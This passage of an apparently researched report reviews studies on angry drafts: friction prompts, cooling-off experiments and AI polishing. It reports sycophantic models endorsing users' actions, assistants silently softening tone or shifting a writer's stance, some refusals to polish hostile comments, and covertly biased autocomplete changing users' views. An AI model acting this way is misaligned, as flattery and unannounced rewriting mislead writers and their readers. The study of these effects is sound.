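Hiding offensive content from readers, by contrast, seems to have no effect on the people who write it. Grüning and Katsaros ran two randomised trials on Nextdoor with 100,000 users each. In 2022 the site hid offensive comments only after another member had reported them, which cut views of such comments by 12%. From November 2023 it scored posts and comments as soon as members wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial reduced the number of offensive posts or comments members wrote, or changed how often they visited the site.

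Grüning and Katsaros also described an earlier study of Facebook, in which removing a comment and notifying its author made the author less likely to post similar comments later, while quietly hiding the comment did not. Together with the Twitter trial, this suggests that writers change their habits only when told there is a problem, though the studies differ in too many ways to prove it. If it is true, silent softening would be a poor way to change how people write, in addition to its other faults.

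### From a Reply button to a chat window

Twitter's prompt reached people who had just clicked "Reply". Katsaros and colleagues designed it for people in a hot state, and they named retribution and moral outrage as other motives that would need different remedies. The resident with the Holt draft has already opened another program and pasted in the text, which is a kind of pause. The resident may also be just as furious about the library next week. This suggests that a bare "Do you want to review this?" would achieve less in a chat window than it did on Twitter. But someone who has asked for editing help may take a comment more seriously than someone who hasn't.

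The messages would also differ. Twitter's prompt covered only replies, so the Holt draft could not have triggered it as a new post. An assistant that commented on every furious draft would also cover a much wider range of messages than Twitter tested, which were mostly rude. A smaller share would contain insults to remove, and more would express legitimate anger that the comment would interrupt. Katsaros and colleagues didn't report separate results for political replies.

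Twitter users who chose "Edit" had to rewrite the message themselves. An AI assistant can immediately suggest a milder sentence, which might well raise the share of people who revise (a later section covers trials of suggested rewrites). It can also answer objections, which makes it more like the chatbot that *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tested on Reddit users who had posted toxic comments.

The fading effect is the finding most likely to apply to AI assistants, since there is no obvious reason why people would tire of a repeated notice on Twitter but not in an assistant. Someone who writes to the council every week could see the same comment dozens of times a year. OpenAI also warns that needless confirmations train users to click through them. A comment that changes with the draft may hold people's attention longer than a fixed notice, but these trials didn't test that.

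This is a reason for an assistant to comment only on drafts with a specific fault the writer can fix. "Can you link to the record of the payment?", like Wikipedia's request for a source, gives the resident something to do. A comment closer to Twitter's prompt, such as "This may come across as hostile", presumably tells the resident nothing new, because they called Holt a disgrace on purpose.

Platforms and writers also want different things from a prompt. Twitter counted offensive replies, Reddit counted posts that survived moderation, and Wikipedia counted edits that other volunteers left alone. Those measures make sense for a company or community that has to deal with what people post. An assistant works for the writer, but Katsaros and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how the prompt had affected the people who saw it.

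## Do angry writers regret what they send, and does a pause help?

Adding friction for the writer's own sake makes sense only if angry people send messages they later regret and a pause would change their minds. In surveys, some people report such regret, but the surveys don't show how often angry messages lead to it. The evidence that a pause helps is mixed, and the results depend on how long the pause lasts and what the person does during it.

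### What people regret posting

Wang, Leon and colleagues (2013), in *From Facebook Regrets to Facebook Privacy Nudges*, combined their 2011 research on regretted Facebook posts with a later trial of ways to prevent them. Of 321 Facebook users surveyed, 66 (21%) said they had regretted a post, as did 11 of the 19 people who gave interviews and kept diaries. In a second survey, 492 people who had regretted a post answered questions about the one they regretted most.

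Respondents often mentioned anger. One woman swore publicly at a customer who, she said, hated women. An employee facing disciplinary action attacked the company, forgetting that the managers were Facebook friends. Another respondent, who called someone a "desperate loser", would have learned nothing new from a warning. This person already knew that the post would hurt and that they would probably regret it, but "at that time I just didn't care".

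Anger was only one of many causes of regret. People also regretted posting party photos, happily announcing a new boyfriend, and congratulating a friend who turned out not to be pregnant. Often the problem was who could see the post rather than its tone. One person complained about a job interview and then remembered that former employers could read the post.

The article has few political examples, and they don't show an angry writer who later calms down. One respondent posted religious beliefs under a name also tied to a business, and people who disagreed left the business bad reviews. Another made a joke about the Border Patrol and offended a friend whose husband was an agent. Neither described being angry. The business owner may still have believed the post and regretted only the bad reviews. A pause helps in such a case only if the writer uses it to think about who will read the post.

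These surveys counted people who had at least one regret, not the posts they regretted. Someone who had posted every day for years and regretted one post counted the same as someone who regretted a post every week. Wang and colleagues also didn't report how many people were glad they had sent an angry post, or wished they had spoken up when they stayed quiet. So an assistant can't use the 21% figure to estimate how likely the resident is to regret the Holt draft.

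### A ten-second countdown on Facebook

In the summer of 2012, Wang and colleagues tested three changes to Facebook's posting box with 21 users in Pittsburgh and Syracuse. One showed writers the profile pictures of five people who could see the post. Another started a ten-second countdown after the writer clicked "Post", with buttons to edit, cancel or post immediately. The third added a notice to the countdown, such as "Other people may perceive your post as negative". The software chose the notice by adding up scores from a list of 2,477 words and phrases, much as MoodWatch had done twelve years earlier.

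Participants used Facebook as normal for about eleven days and then with one of the changes for about twelve. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues report no statistically significant effect on posting in the logs, but in their methods they say they ran no statistical tests because the sample was so small. The trial is therefore better read as 21 case studies than as evidence that countdowns don't work.

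Some cases are encouraging. One man with the countdown made over seven fewer posts a day, and his posts with sensitive content fell from ten to none. But he said much of what he held back was trivial, such as "hahaha". Another man said he used the ten seconds to make a venting post "a bit more publicly acceptable". He believed the delay had made him post less often, but his logs showed no change.

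Participants generally liked the countdown, partly because it let them fix typos, but they mostly disliked the notices. One woman got a notice for writing "damn the Steelers rock", which is praise for a football team, and changed "damn" to "dang". Another said she was expressing a legitimate opinion, or being sarcastic in a way her friends would understand, and she stopped paying attention after the first few notices. A man who got a notice for swearing posted a complaint about it that contained more swearing. He then drafted a post about wanting to try out bad words to see how Facebook would react, but cancelled it.

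When the researchers showed the notice to a participant who had used only the countdown, she raised a different objection, that people sometimes post things that sound negative because "they need others' empathy and support". A classifier can correctly label such a message negative and still lead to the wrong advice.

The software also annoyed people because technical faults sometimes stopped their posts from appearing. A six-week follow-up trial with 28 users again found that people could see a delay as both helpful and annoying.

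The profile pictures may be the most useful of the three ideas for a writing assistant. One woman cancelled a snide remark when a colleague's face appeared under it. The picture reminded her that the colleague could see the remark, without any criticism of her language. An assistant inside an email program could do the same with a line such as "This will go to all 40 people on the residents' list." A chatbot would first have to ask where the message was going.

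Wang and colleagues couldn't measure whether any of this prevented regret, because people regret only a small fraction of their posts, and even fewer within the days such a trial lasts. The much larger Twitter trial tracked deleted tweets, a rough measure of regret, and the prompt made no difference to them.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a more conversational version, such as "You sound upset. Would you like to rephrase your post?" Any chatbot can now do this, but the participants also disliked being judged, and understanding sarcasm and football better wouldn't necessarily change that.

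### What waiting does to an angry decision

If anger is driving a decision, the person should choose differently once it fades, even without learning anything new. Economists have tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum such as €10 with a stranger, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares. If not, both get nothing. People commonly refuse €1 even though doing so leaves them €1 poorer, and one explanation is that unfair offers make them angry.

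Grimm and Mengel (*Let me sleep on it*, 2010) ran the ultimatum game with 168 students at Maastricht University. All responders saw their offer immediately. Half then decided right away and filled in a questionnaire afterwards, while the other half filled in the questionnaire first, which delayed their decision by about ten minutes. The delay raised acceptance of €1 offers from 0% to 66% and of €2 offers from 16% to 75%. It made no significant difference to higher offers, which people had less reason to resent.

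These are very large effects for a ten-minute pause. But each condition had only 42 responders, and many of them received higher offers, so each percentage for low offers comes from a small group.

A bigger experiment with a longer wait found a much smaller effect. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (*Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, 2008) recruited 1,250 people, mostly students, to play the ultimatum game online. The proposer could offer an even split or keep eight units and give the responder two. Responders accepted or rejected the offer, then learned that they could change their decision 24 hours later. For some participants, each unit was a euro in cash. For others, it was a lottery ticket with a small chance of winning €500, also worth a euro on average. The table shows the results for 8:2 offers.

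| Payment | Refused at first | Refused after 24 hours | Switched to accepting | Switched to refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 40 of 94 (43%) | 37 of 94 (39%) | 9 | 6 |
| Lottery tickets | 31 of 112 (28%) | 23 of 112 (21%) | 11 | 3 |

Oechssler and colleagues concluded that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high. The fall in the lottery group is statistically significant on the one-sided test they used (p = 0.029), but a two-sided test gives about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Waiting a day changed almost nothing in the cash group.

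Ten minutes may have done more than a day because the students in Maastricht hadn't yet decided when their wait began. The online players had, and people may be reluctant to reverse a decision, as Oechssler and colleagues acknowledged. The experiments differ in other ways too, but this difference matters for writing assistants because someone who has already written an angry draft and asked for help with it is probably closer to the online players.

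What people do while they wait also seems to matter. In five experiments on anger and punishment, Wang, Sivanathan and colleagues (2011), in *Retribution and emotional regulation*, found that a delay generally reduced how much people punished someone who had failed to cooperate, because it reduced their negative emotions. People with a distracting task during the delay punished less, but those who dwelt on their feelings punished more, and the delay made no difference for those who tried to see the situation differently.

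This fits the Maastricht result, since filling in a questionnaire is a distraction. An hour's wait proposed by an assistant may help less, because the resident may well spend it rereading the draft and thinking about Holt. A long editing session may not count as a pause either, since someone who spends twenty minutes sharpening an attack on a councillor is still thinking about what she did.

The later decision may not be the better one. Grimm and Mengel pointed out that if the delayed choice shows what people really want, it is unclear what the immediate choice shows. Accepting €2 leaves the responder richer, but refusing punishes a stingy stranger, and some people may value that even when calm. In the cash version of the online game, 39% still refused a day later. None of these experimenters reported asking responders whether they regretted their decision, so the results show that waiting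 changes some angry choices, but not whether people were glad of the change.

### Venting to a chatbot

Some people vent to a chatbot before deciding whether to send anything, based on the popular idea that anger builds up and expressing it brings relief. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing, meditation and muscle relaxation, reduced anger and aggression. Activities that raise the heart rate did not do so on average, and jogging tended to make anger worse.

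Typing to a chatbot is different from jogging or hitting a punchbag, and the review doesn't settle how it affects anger. The effect probably depends largely on the chatbot's replies. A reply like "That's outrageous, what else has she done?" invites the resident to dwell on their feelings, which made people more punitive in the delay experiments. Asking what the resident wants the council to do now at least changes the subject.

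The review also gives an assistant little reason to recommend breathing exercises to someone who, like the resident, has asked for help editing four sentences. Such advice would suit a person who says "I need to calm down before I answer this", because that person has asked for help with the anger.

### When the assistant simply goes along

Research on real conversations with Anthropic's Claude gives some idea of what happens when the assistant adds no friction. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning has accepted the paper as a poster for its 2026 meeting.

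The researchers looked for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values. They called the last of these action distortion. They could rarely see what anyone did after a chat, so they mainly measured the potential for it. A conversation had this potential if the user handed the AI a decision or action involving personal values. Typical cases were ready-to-send messages to romantic interests and relatives. An AI model rated each conversation, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. According to Anthropic, the potential for action distortion was severe in about 1 in 6,000 conversations and mild in roughly 1 in 50.

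In about 50 instances, users appeared to have acted on what Claude gave them, typically by sending messages it had drafted or coached them to write to romantic interests, relatives and ex-partners. Many came back and expressed regret, with comments such as "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me".

This is the most direct evidence available that people regret messages written with an AI assistant, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, because users who were happy with a message they sent had less reason to return and tell Claude. The cases were also mostly personal rather than political, and people were bothered partly because the words weren't theirs. That concern doesn't apply to the Holt draft, which the resident wrote. If anything, "it wasn't me" is a warning about heavy rewriting, and it applies equally whether the assistant makes a message calmer or more confrontational.

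Politics may be closer to another pattern Anthropic described, in which Claude confirmed users' false beliefs and the users then acted on them. Some sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most kept their beliefs, expressed no regret and still rated the conversations favourably. Signs that a user had acted on any of the three kinds of distortion were slightly more common in conversations about society and culture (about 0.65%) than in those about relationships and lifestyle (about 0.57%). Anthropic didn't report how many of the society and culture conversations were political.

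Regret is therefore an unreliable guide to which messages needed a second look. If the resident wrongly believes that Holt took a bribe, and the assistant agrees, the resident may not regret the message until a solicitor's letter arrives.

An assistant that agrees too readily can also make a quarrel worse. The *China Youth Daily* survey collected opinions about this, but Myra Cheng and colleagues tested it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. People who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also rated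 those answers as better.

These conflicts, too, were between people who knew each other. The finding applies fairly well to a reply to a neighbour who votes the other way, since both people have to go on living in the same street. It applies less clearly to Holt, because a voter who wants a councillor out of office doesn't necessarily have a relationship to repair.

An assistant can also edit the resident's post without agreeing with it, for example by correcting the commas without calling the post powerful or saying that Holt deserves it. Leaving out the praise avoids some of the risk that Cheng and colleagues found, and it doesn't slow the writer down.

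### Ten seconds, an hour and a closed library

A ten-second countdown and an hour's wait probably have different effects, though designers tend to group all delays together. Ten seconds is enough to reread a post, catch a typo or notice a colleague among the readers. Anger is very unlikely to fade that quickly, and participants in the Facebook trial mostly said they used the countdown to proofread and reconsider their wording. The waits that changed angry decisions in the ultimatum games lasted ten minutes or a day.

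None of these experiments compared a pause of a few seconds with one of an hour, so recommending an exact length is guesswork. If distraction matters more than the length of the pause, "look at it again after dinner" might be better advice than "wait 60 minutes". An email program that delays messages should probably have an obvious button for ending the wait, since some participants in Wang and colleagues' study wanted theirs to be more noticeable.

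A longer wait can make a message arrive too late. A complaint about yesterday's council meeting can usually wait until tomorrow, but a comment on tonight's vote has to arrive before the vote.

None of these experiments involved a political message, and political anger may not pass in the way they assume. A player who gets a bad offer from an anonymous stranger has no further dealings with them, and nothing happens overnight to renew the anger. The resident will walk past the closed library next week, hear neighbours complain about it and perhaps read another statement from Holt. The resident's immediate anger may fade while the grievance remains, and the experiments don't separate the two.

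A wait might still help a writer whose anger lasts. The next morning, the resident could be just as furious about the library but notice that the claim "She took money from Brightwater Homes" came from something a neighbour said. But that improvement would come from checking a fact, and an assistant can prompt the check immediately by asking where the claim comes from.

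## What happens to an angry draft when an AI is asked only to polish it?

An assistant that adds no friction can still change an angry message. When asked only to polish a draft, some models remove much of its hostility without mentioning it, and many also slightly shift the opinion it expresses. How much the message changes depends heavily on the model and the wording of the request. Developers can largely prevent models from softening the tone without saying so, but keeping the writer's position intact looks harder.

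### From the sender's hostility to the reader's estimate

Chen and Chen treat polishing as a channel between two people. A sender with some level of hostility writes a message, a polisher (here a language model) rewrites it, and a reader estimates the sender's hostility from the new text. If polishing removes only clutter, the reader should estimate hostility as accurately from the polished text as from the original.

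Chen and Chen treated people's toxicity ratings of the original comments as the true values for hostility, and checked the reader's estimates against them. The reader was a language model that they trained to predict those ratings from the original text, so no person read the polished versions. Four small open-weight models polished the comments in response to the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning."

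The main score, retention, is the ratio of two correlations. Chen and Chen first compared the reader's ranking of the original comments, from least to most toxic, with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.830, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the same reader ranked the comments polished by Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation with the human ranking fell to 0.345. Dividing 0.345 by 0.830 gives the 42% retention mentioned earlier. For Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the second correlation was 0.783, so retention was 94%.

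The 42% retention figure measures how well the comments kept their ranking by hostility, not how much hostility was left. If a polisher made every comment exactly half as hostile, retention would be 100% because the ranking would stay the same. Llama changed the ranking by making hostile comments resemble mild ones. Chen and Chen give the example of two comments that people had rated 0.17 and 0.89 for toxicity. The reader scored the originals 0.33 and 0.93 but the polished versions 0.04 and 0.01, so the more hostile comment now looked like the milder one. In one of the two, Llama changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

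Chen and Chen's compression curve shows that Llama's polishing reduced toxicity most in the most toxic comments. The curve plots the reader's average toxicity score for polished comments against its average score for the originals. If polishing changed nothing, the curve would be a straight line with a slope of 1. Llama's curve has a slope of 0.59 among the milder comments and 0.06 among the more toxic ones, where a comment that started out a full point more toxic than another ended up, on average, only 0.06 points more toxic. The reader's scores fell by 1.88 standard deviations in the most toxic fifth of comments and by 0.16 in the least toxic fifth.

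Much of this comes from deleting a few obvious features. Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it, repeated punctuation from 84% and intensifiers from 65%. Qwen3-14B removed profanity from only 26%. The Holt draft has no swearing or exclamation marks, so a model polishing it has less to delete. A model might keep "disgrace" where it would delete a swear word, though these figures can't confirm that.

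Rewording alone doesn't seem to explain the loss of toxicity. Across all the models and requests, toxicity retention fell by 9.7 percentage points for each additional 10% of the text that a polisher changed. Chen and Chen also translated the comments into German and back, which changed 21% of the text. The trend predicts a loss of about 20 points, but the actual loss was 8. Unlike the translation software, the polishers were apparently applying a standard of good prose that included courtesy.

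Llama also declined to polish 7.5% of the comments in the toxicity set, almost all of them at the hostile end, while the Qwen models declined almost none. The 42% figure excludes these refusals. If the refusal text counts as the message the reader receives, retention drops to 31%.

### Can readers learn to see through the polish?

If an AI always changed "furious" to "disappointed", readers might soon learn that "disappointed" meant "furious". Chen and Chen call this a shift, because the information is still there in another form. They call it a collapse when the AI turns different messages into nearly the same text, so readers can't tell which sender was angrier.

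To separate the two, they trained a new reader on polished comments, paired with the human ratings of the originals. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.533. The old reader's correlation had fallen from 0.830 to 0.345, so the new reader recovered 39% of the drop. A larger model, or a person who knows the sender, might recover more, so this is the limit for only one kind of reader.

Disclosing the polishing alone helped much less. When Chen and Chen told a language model that an AI had polished each message and asked it to judge what the original writer felt, the gap closed by only 6%. A councillor who suspects that residents use AI is probably in a similar position. She can't assume that every courteous letter comes from a furious resident, because some come from people who are only mildly annoyed.

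Most of the errors involve people who use the polisher. In a simulation where half the senders polished with Llama, ranking messages by toxicity identified 73% of the most hostile tenth among those who wrote unaided, but only 6% among those who polished. A council that sorted its inbox this way would be more likely to notice an angry resident who wrote without help than an equally angry neighbour who polished. Some writers would be glad to have their anger overlooked, and a later section covers whether the loss matters politically.

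### The wording of the request

Chen and Chen repeated the test with three other requests. One was to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation. Another was to polish the message but preserve the writer's exact tone and emotional intensity, "including how angry, polite, sarcastic or distressed it sounds". The third was to make the message more professional.

| Request | Qwen3-14B: text changed | Qwen3-14B: toxicity signal kept | Llama-3.1-8B: text changed | Llama-3.1-8B: toxicity signal kept |
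|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix grammar only | 3% | 100% | 6% | 98% |
| Polish, keep exact tone | 2% | 100% | 37% | 64% |
| Polish, keep meaning | 10% | 94% | 36% | 42% |
| Make more professional | 29% | 60% | 63% | 28% |

When asked to keep the exact tone, Qwen3-14B kept it fully, but only because it changed almost nothing. Llama rewrote as much as before and still lost about a third of the signal. It declined 1.1% of the toxic comments, down from 7.5%.

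When asked to fix the grammar, both models kept nearly everything in the draft. A developer could therefore have the assistant treat "polish" as a request for corrections and offer to change the tone separately.

"Make it professional" is different because someone who clicks a button with that label has more or less asked for softening, so the softening isn't silent. Even Qwen3-14B lost 40% of the toxicity signal with that instruction.

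These were small models, and Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024. They polished single English messages with no surrounding conversation. The gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B suggests that more careful models soften drafts less, but four models are too few to establish a trend, let alone predict what a leading assistant does.

### Calmer but more extreme

The best evidence on leading assistants comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In its main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals, such as compulsory Covid-19 vaccination. For each proposal, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT produced another paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs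 without knowing that AI had written some of them.

Readers thought the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs were less angry, by 3.7 points on a 100-point scale, and friendlier, by 4.5 points. They also thought these writers held more extreme political opinions, by 4.5 points, and were more confident, by 7.8. All three assistants shifted the ratings in broadly the same directions.

Those figures pool several kinds of help. Sometimes the model was given only a number showing how far the writer agreed with the proposal, sometimes a list of bullet points and sometimes the whole paragraph, and only the last resembles polishing. Averaged over all 20 qualities that readers rated on the scale, the AI's effect was 10.5 points when the model worked from a number, 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" a full paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" one. Polishing therefore still caused distortion,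 though less than ghostwriting did.

Röttger and colleagues assigned the proposals at random, and someone writing about a randomly chosen policy is seldom furious. This may help explain why anger fell by only 3.7 points, which may look small beside what Llama did to toxic comments. They also found that the AI's effect on every rated scale depended on where the writer started. Hesitant writers gained 18.3 points in confidence, while already confident ones gained only 2.6. Anger followed the same pattern, so the angriest paragraphs lost more than average, which fits Chen and Chen's compression curve. Some of that larger drop would happen without the AI, because a paragraph that ten readers happened to find very angry would probably score lower with ten others.

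Letting writers check the result didn't help much. They changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Yet most said they wouldn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. In a second study, Röttger and colleagues showed writers a notice that AI tends to do this, but it didn't reliably change how often they edited or which version they chose. A notice that named the specific change, such as "I replaced 'disgrace' with 'disappointment'", might work better, but the researchers tested only general notices.

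Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't clearly help either. In a third study, which used bullet points, the instruction reduced the extra extremity from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell to 3.4 points when the AI generated several versions and a trained scoring model picked the one it predicted would distort least. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph 49% of the time instead of 59%, probably because the chosen versions also sounded less confident and less clear. A company that judges its assistant by which text users pick therefore has a reason not to reduce the distortion.

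The three models were leading assistants when the study began in June 2025, but newer ones have since replaced them. Röttger and colleagues expect the general pattern to last because they suspect it comes from training models on human preferences, and people like text that sounds informed and confident.

### Why edited text can contain more emotional words

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that AI editing adds emotion, which seems to contradict all this. The researchers took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with comments from a human expert, and asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise them. They compared the results with the students' own revisions and counted words that a standard dictionary links to emotions.

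The students' revisions barely changed those counts. The models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. (The paper's introduction describes this as "roughly doubling", which overstates it.)

Both findings can be true because they rest on different measures. A count of emotional words doesn't show how angry the writer sounds. If an assistant changes "Councillor Holt is a disgrace" to "Councillor Holt's alarming decision is a painful betrayal of our wonderful community", the new sentence has more emotional words, some of them positive, but sounds less furious and more like a press release. Chen and Chen's results on distress are consistent with this. Llama made calm messages seem considerably more distressed and already distressed ones only a little more so, which raised the average while narrowing the differences between people.

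The models also removed 40% to 60% of the pronouns in general revisions, and 31% to 56% even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits. This could matter for the resident's third sentence, because neighbours would no longer learn how one particular person feels if "I'm furious" became "The closure is outrageous". But in Chen and Chen's short messages, Llama removed first-person pronouns only 5% of the time, so models may do this mostly in essays.

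Abdulhai and colleagues found more worrying changes when they asked for grammar corrections only. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because the perks didn't outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason and left the conclusion unsupported. It also added a clause about introducing the cars efficiently to enjoy their advantages. This is one example, but the measured changes in meaning from AI edits were also larger than those from the students' own revisions.

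That makes the grammar-only results in Chen and Chen's test look less reassuring. The expert's comments, which covered content as well as wording, may have prompted some of the changes, but the emotional shifts were even larger when the models worked without the comments. Length may be a better explanation, because an essay has many more sentences for a model to tidy than a post about a library.

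### Edits that change the writer's position

A change of tone can also change the position a post appears to take. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and Donald Trump. Eight models were open-weight, from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Some prompts asked for an improved, more engaging or "more polished version" of a post. The models also had a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

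Five classifiers together scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one. Tsirtsis and colleagues focused on edits that kept the writer's side of the issue, since few people would post a text arguing the opposite of what they meant.

On most topics, every model's edits pushed posts in a consistent direction, and that direction was largely the same across model families. For example, the edits tended to favour gun control and disfavour atheism. A model's editing bias correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions it gave when asked directly. Models even gave favourable opinions of atheism but edited posts against it. A test that only asks a model for its opinions could therefore miss bias in its edits.

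Tone seems to explain part of the effect. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which is hard to explain as partisanship. Removing insults from attacks on politicians would produce this result, because a milder attack looks closer to support. The Holt draft also attacks a politician, so softening it could make the resident seem less opposed to her. But softening can't explain everything, since the same model made posts about atheism less favourable to it.

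When Tsirtsis and colleagues added political viewpoints to the models' instructions, the bias shifted towards those viewpoints. For example, as the instructions became more conservative, the tilt in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. A company could change the direction of the bias on purpose or by accident, and users would have no easy way to notice.

The classifiers were right about 87% of the time on the human-written posts, so individual scores are unreliable. No people judged the edited posts. The paper's main real-world example was LinkedIn's button for improving posts, which LinkedIn dropped in 2026 after more than two years.

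### Starting from an opinion instead of a draft

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested a different task. They gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote a short argument for that position. A fresh copy of the same model then read the argument and chose which of the five positions it expressed. The stance preservation rate is the share of cases in which the chosen position matched the assigned one.

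Across 112 propositions, none of the nine models scored above 0.7 with the standard prompts. For seven of them, the most common error was polarisation, where a moderate position came out as a strong one. GPT-5.4 preserved "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time but plain "agree" only 14.7% of the time. Prompting it to check the argument against the assigned position and having it reason more raised its overall preservation rate from 0.593 to 0.775, but polarisation was still the largest error.

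The model can make mistakes both when it writes an argument and when it reads one. In a small follow-up on a single proposition, "The use of AI should be abandoned", nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments. Most of the nine saw disagreement in each of the 20 arguments that were supposed to agree, so the model had written those wrongly. It misread the arguments meant to express mild disagreement, seeing strong disagreement where people did not.

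None of these results came from editing a person's draft, and a resident who pastes in four sentences gives a model far more information than the single word "disagree" does. The results apply better when someone asks for a post from scratch ("write something saying I'm not keen on the library closing") or when a councillor's office uses AI to summarise its letters. Together with Röttger and colleagues' findings, they suggest that people with moderate views should check whether the AI has made them sound surer than they are.

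Abdulhai and colleagues found the opposite in one respect. They had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among those who let it write much of the essay than among people without AI. One plausible explanation is that a model writes a balanced essay when given only a question, but argues for the user's opinion when the prompt includes it. Participants also chose how much to use the AI, and people without a firm view may have relied on it more.

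### How a small bias could spread

Nudging one post slightly hardly matters, but many people use the same few models. Tsirtsis and colleagues explored what might follow with a mathematical model that extends the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard account of how opinions spread through a social network. It gives each person an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, everyone mixes their starting opinion with the average of what their contacts appear to think:

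new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × contacts' apparent opinion

The number λ is the person's stubbornness. At 1 they would ignore everyone else, and at 0 they would drop their starting opinion completely. Without AI, contacts' apparent opinions are their real ones. With AI, each post passes through an editor first:

apparent opinion = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m measures how faithfully it preserves other opinions. The closer m is to 1, the less the AI pulls those opinions towards ν.

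Suppose everyone in a network starts at 0.5, has a stubbornness of 0.2 and posts through an AI with m = 0.9 and a neutral point of 0.7. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. Few readers would notice this bias of 0.02.

After reading one another's posts, everyone moves to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. The AI then edits posts that already lean slightly its way, and they come out at about 0.534. In the next round people move to about 0.528. Each step is smaller than the last, because everyone is still partly attached to their starting opinion, and the process ends when another round changes nothing:

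x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.07)

Solving this gives 0.28x = 0.156, so x is about 0.557. Opinions have moved by 0.057, almost three times the effect of one edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove the general rule for networks where everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much total influence as they receive. The multiplier is (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)), which here is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9.

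The result depends strongly on how stubborn people are. If λ were 0.5 in the same example, the multiplier would be about 0.9, and the long-run shift would be slightly smaller than the shift from a single edit. With this AI, amplification occurs only if people give their starting opinions less than about 47% of the weight. Many people probably give more weight than that to their starting opinions on abortion or their own local library.

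Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with edits that mimicked Gemma's. When 60% of users polished their posts, the long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This was the largest ratio they found, and the shift could still be small if the one-off bias was tiny.

These simulations used a real network but invented opinions. The model also leaves out news, events and conversations away from the platform, and it assumes that readers take a polished post as the writer's true opinion. Biases in different directions might partly cancel out, but the assistants in this study mostly leaned the same way. The model is better treated as a reason to measure even small biases than as a forecast.

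### Do writers come to believe the AI's version?

Working with a biased assistant may change the writer's own opinion directly, as well as through reading other people's posts. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set GPT-3 to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

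*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (AIhub, 2023) reports that people who wrote with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and most didn't notice the bias. Their answers in a survey afterwards also moved towards the assistant's side. The researchers deliberately chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, which presumably made opinions easier to change.

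Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published two newer experiments, on more divisive subjects, in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The experiments had 2,582 participants, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons among the topics. People who saw biased suggestions again ended up closer to the AI's position. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* put the difference at nearly half a point on a five-point scale.

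Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that even people who accepted none of the suggested text shifted their views, so reading the suggestions was apparently enough. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Röttger and colleagues' notices failed in much the same way, so a standard disclaimer seems unlikely to solve the problem of biased editing.

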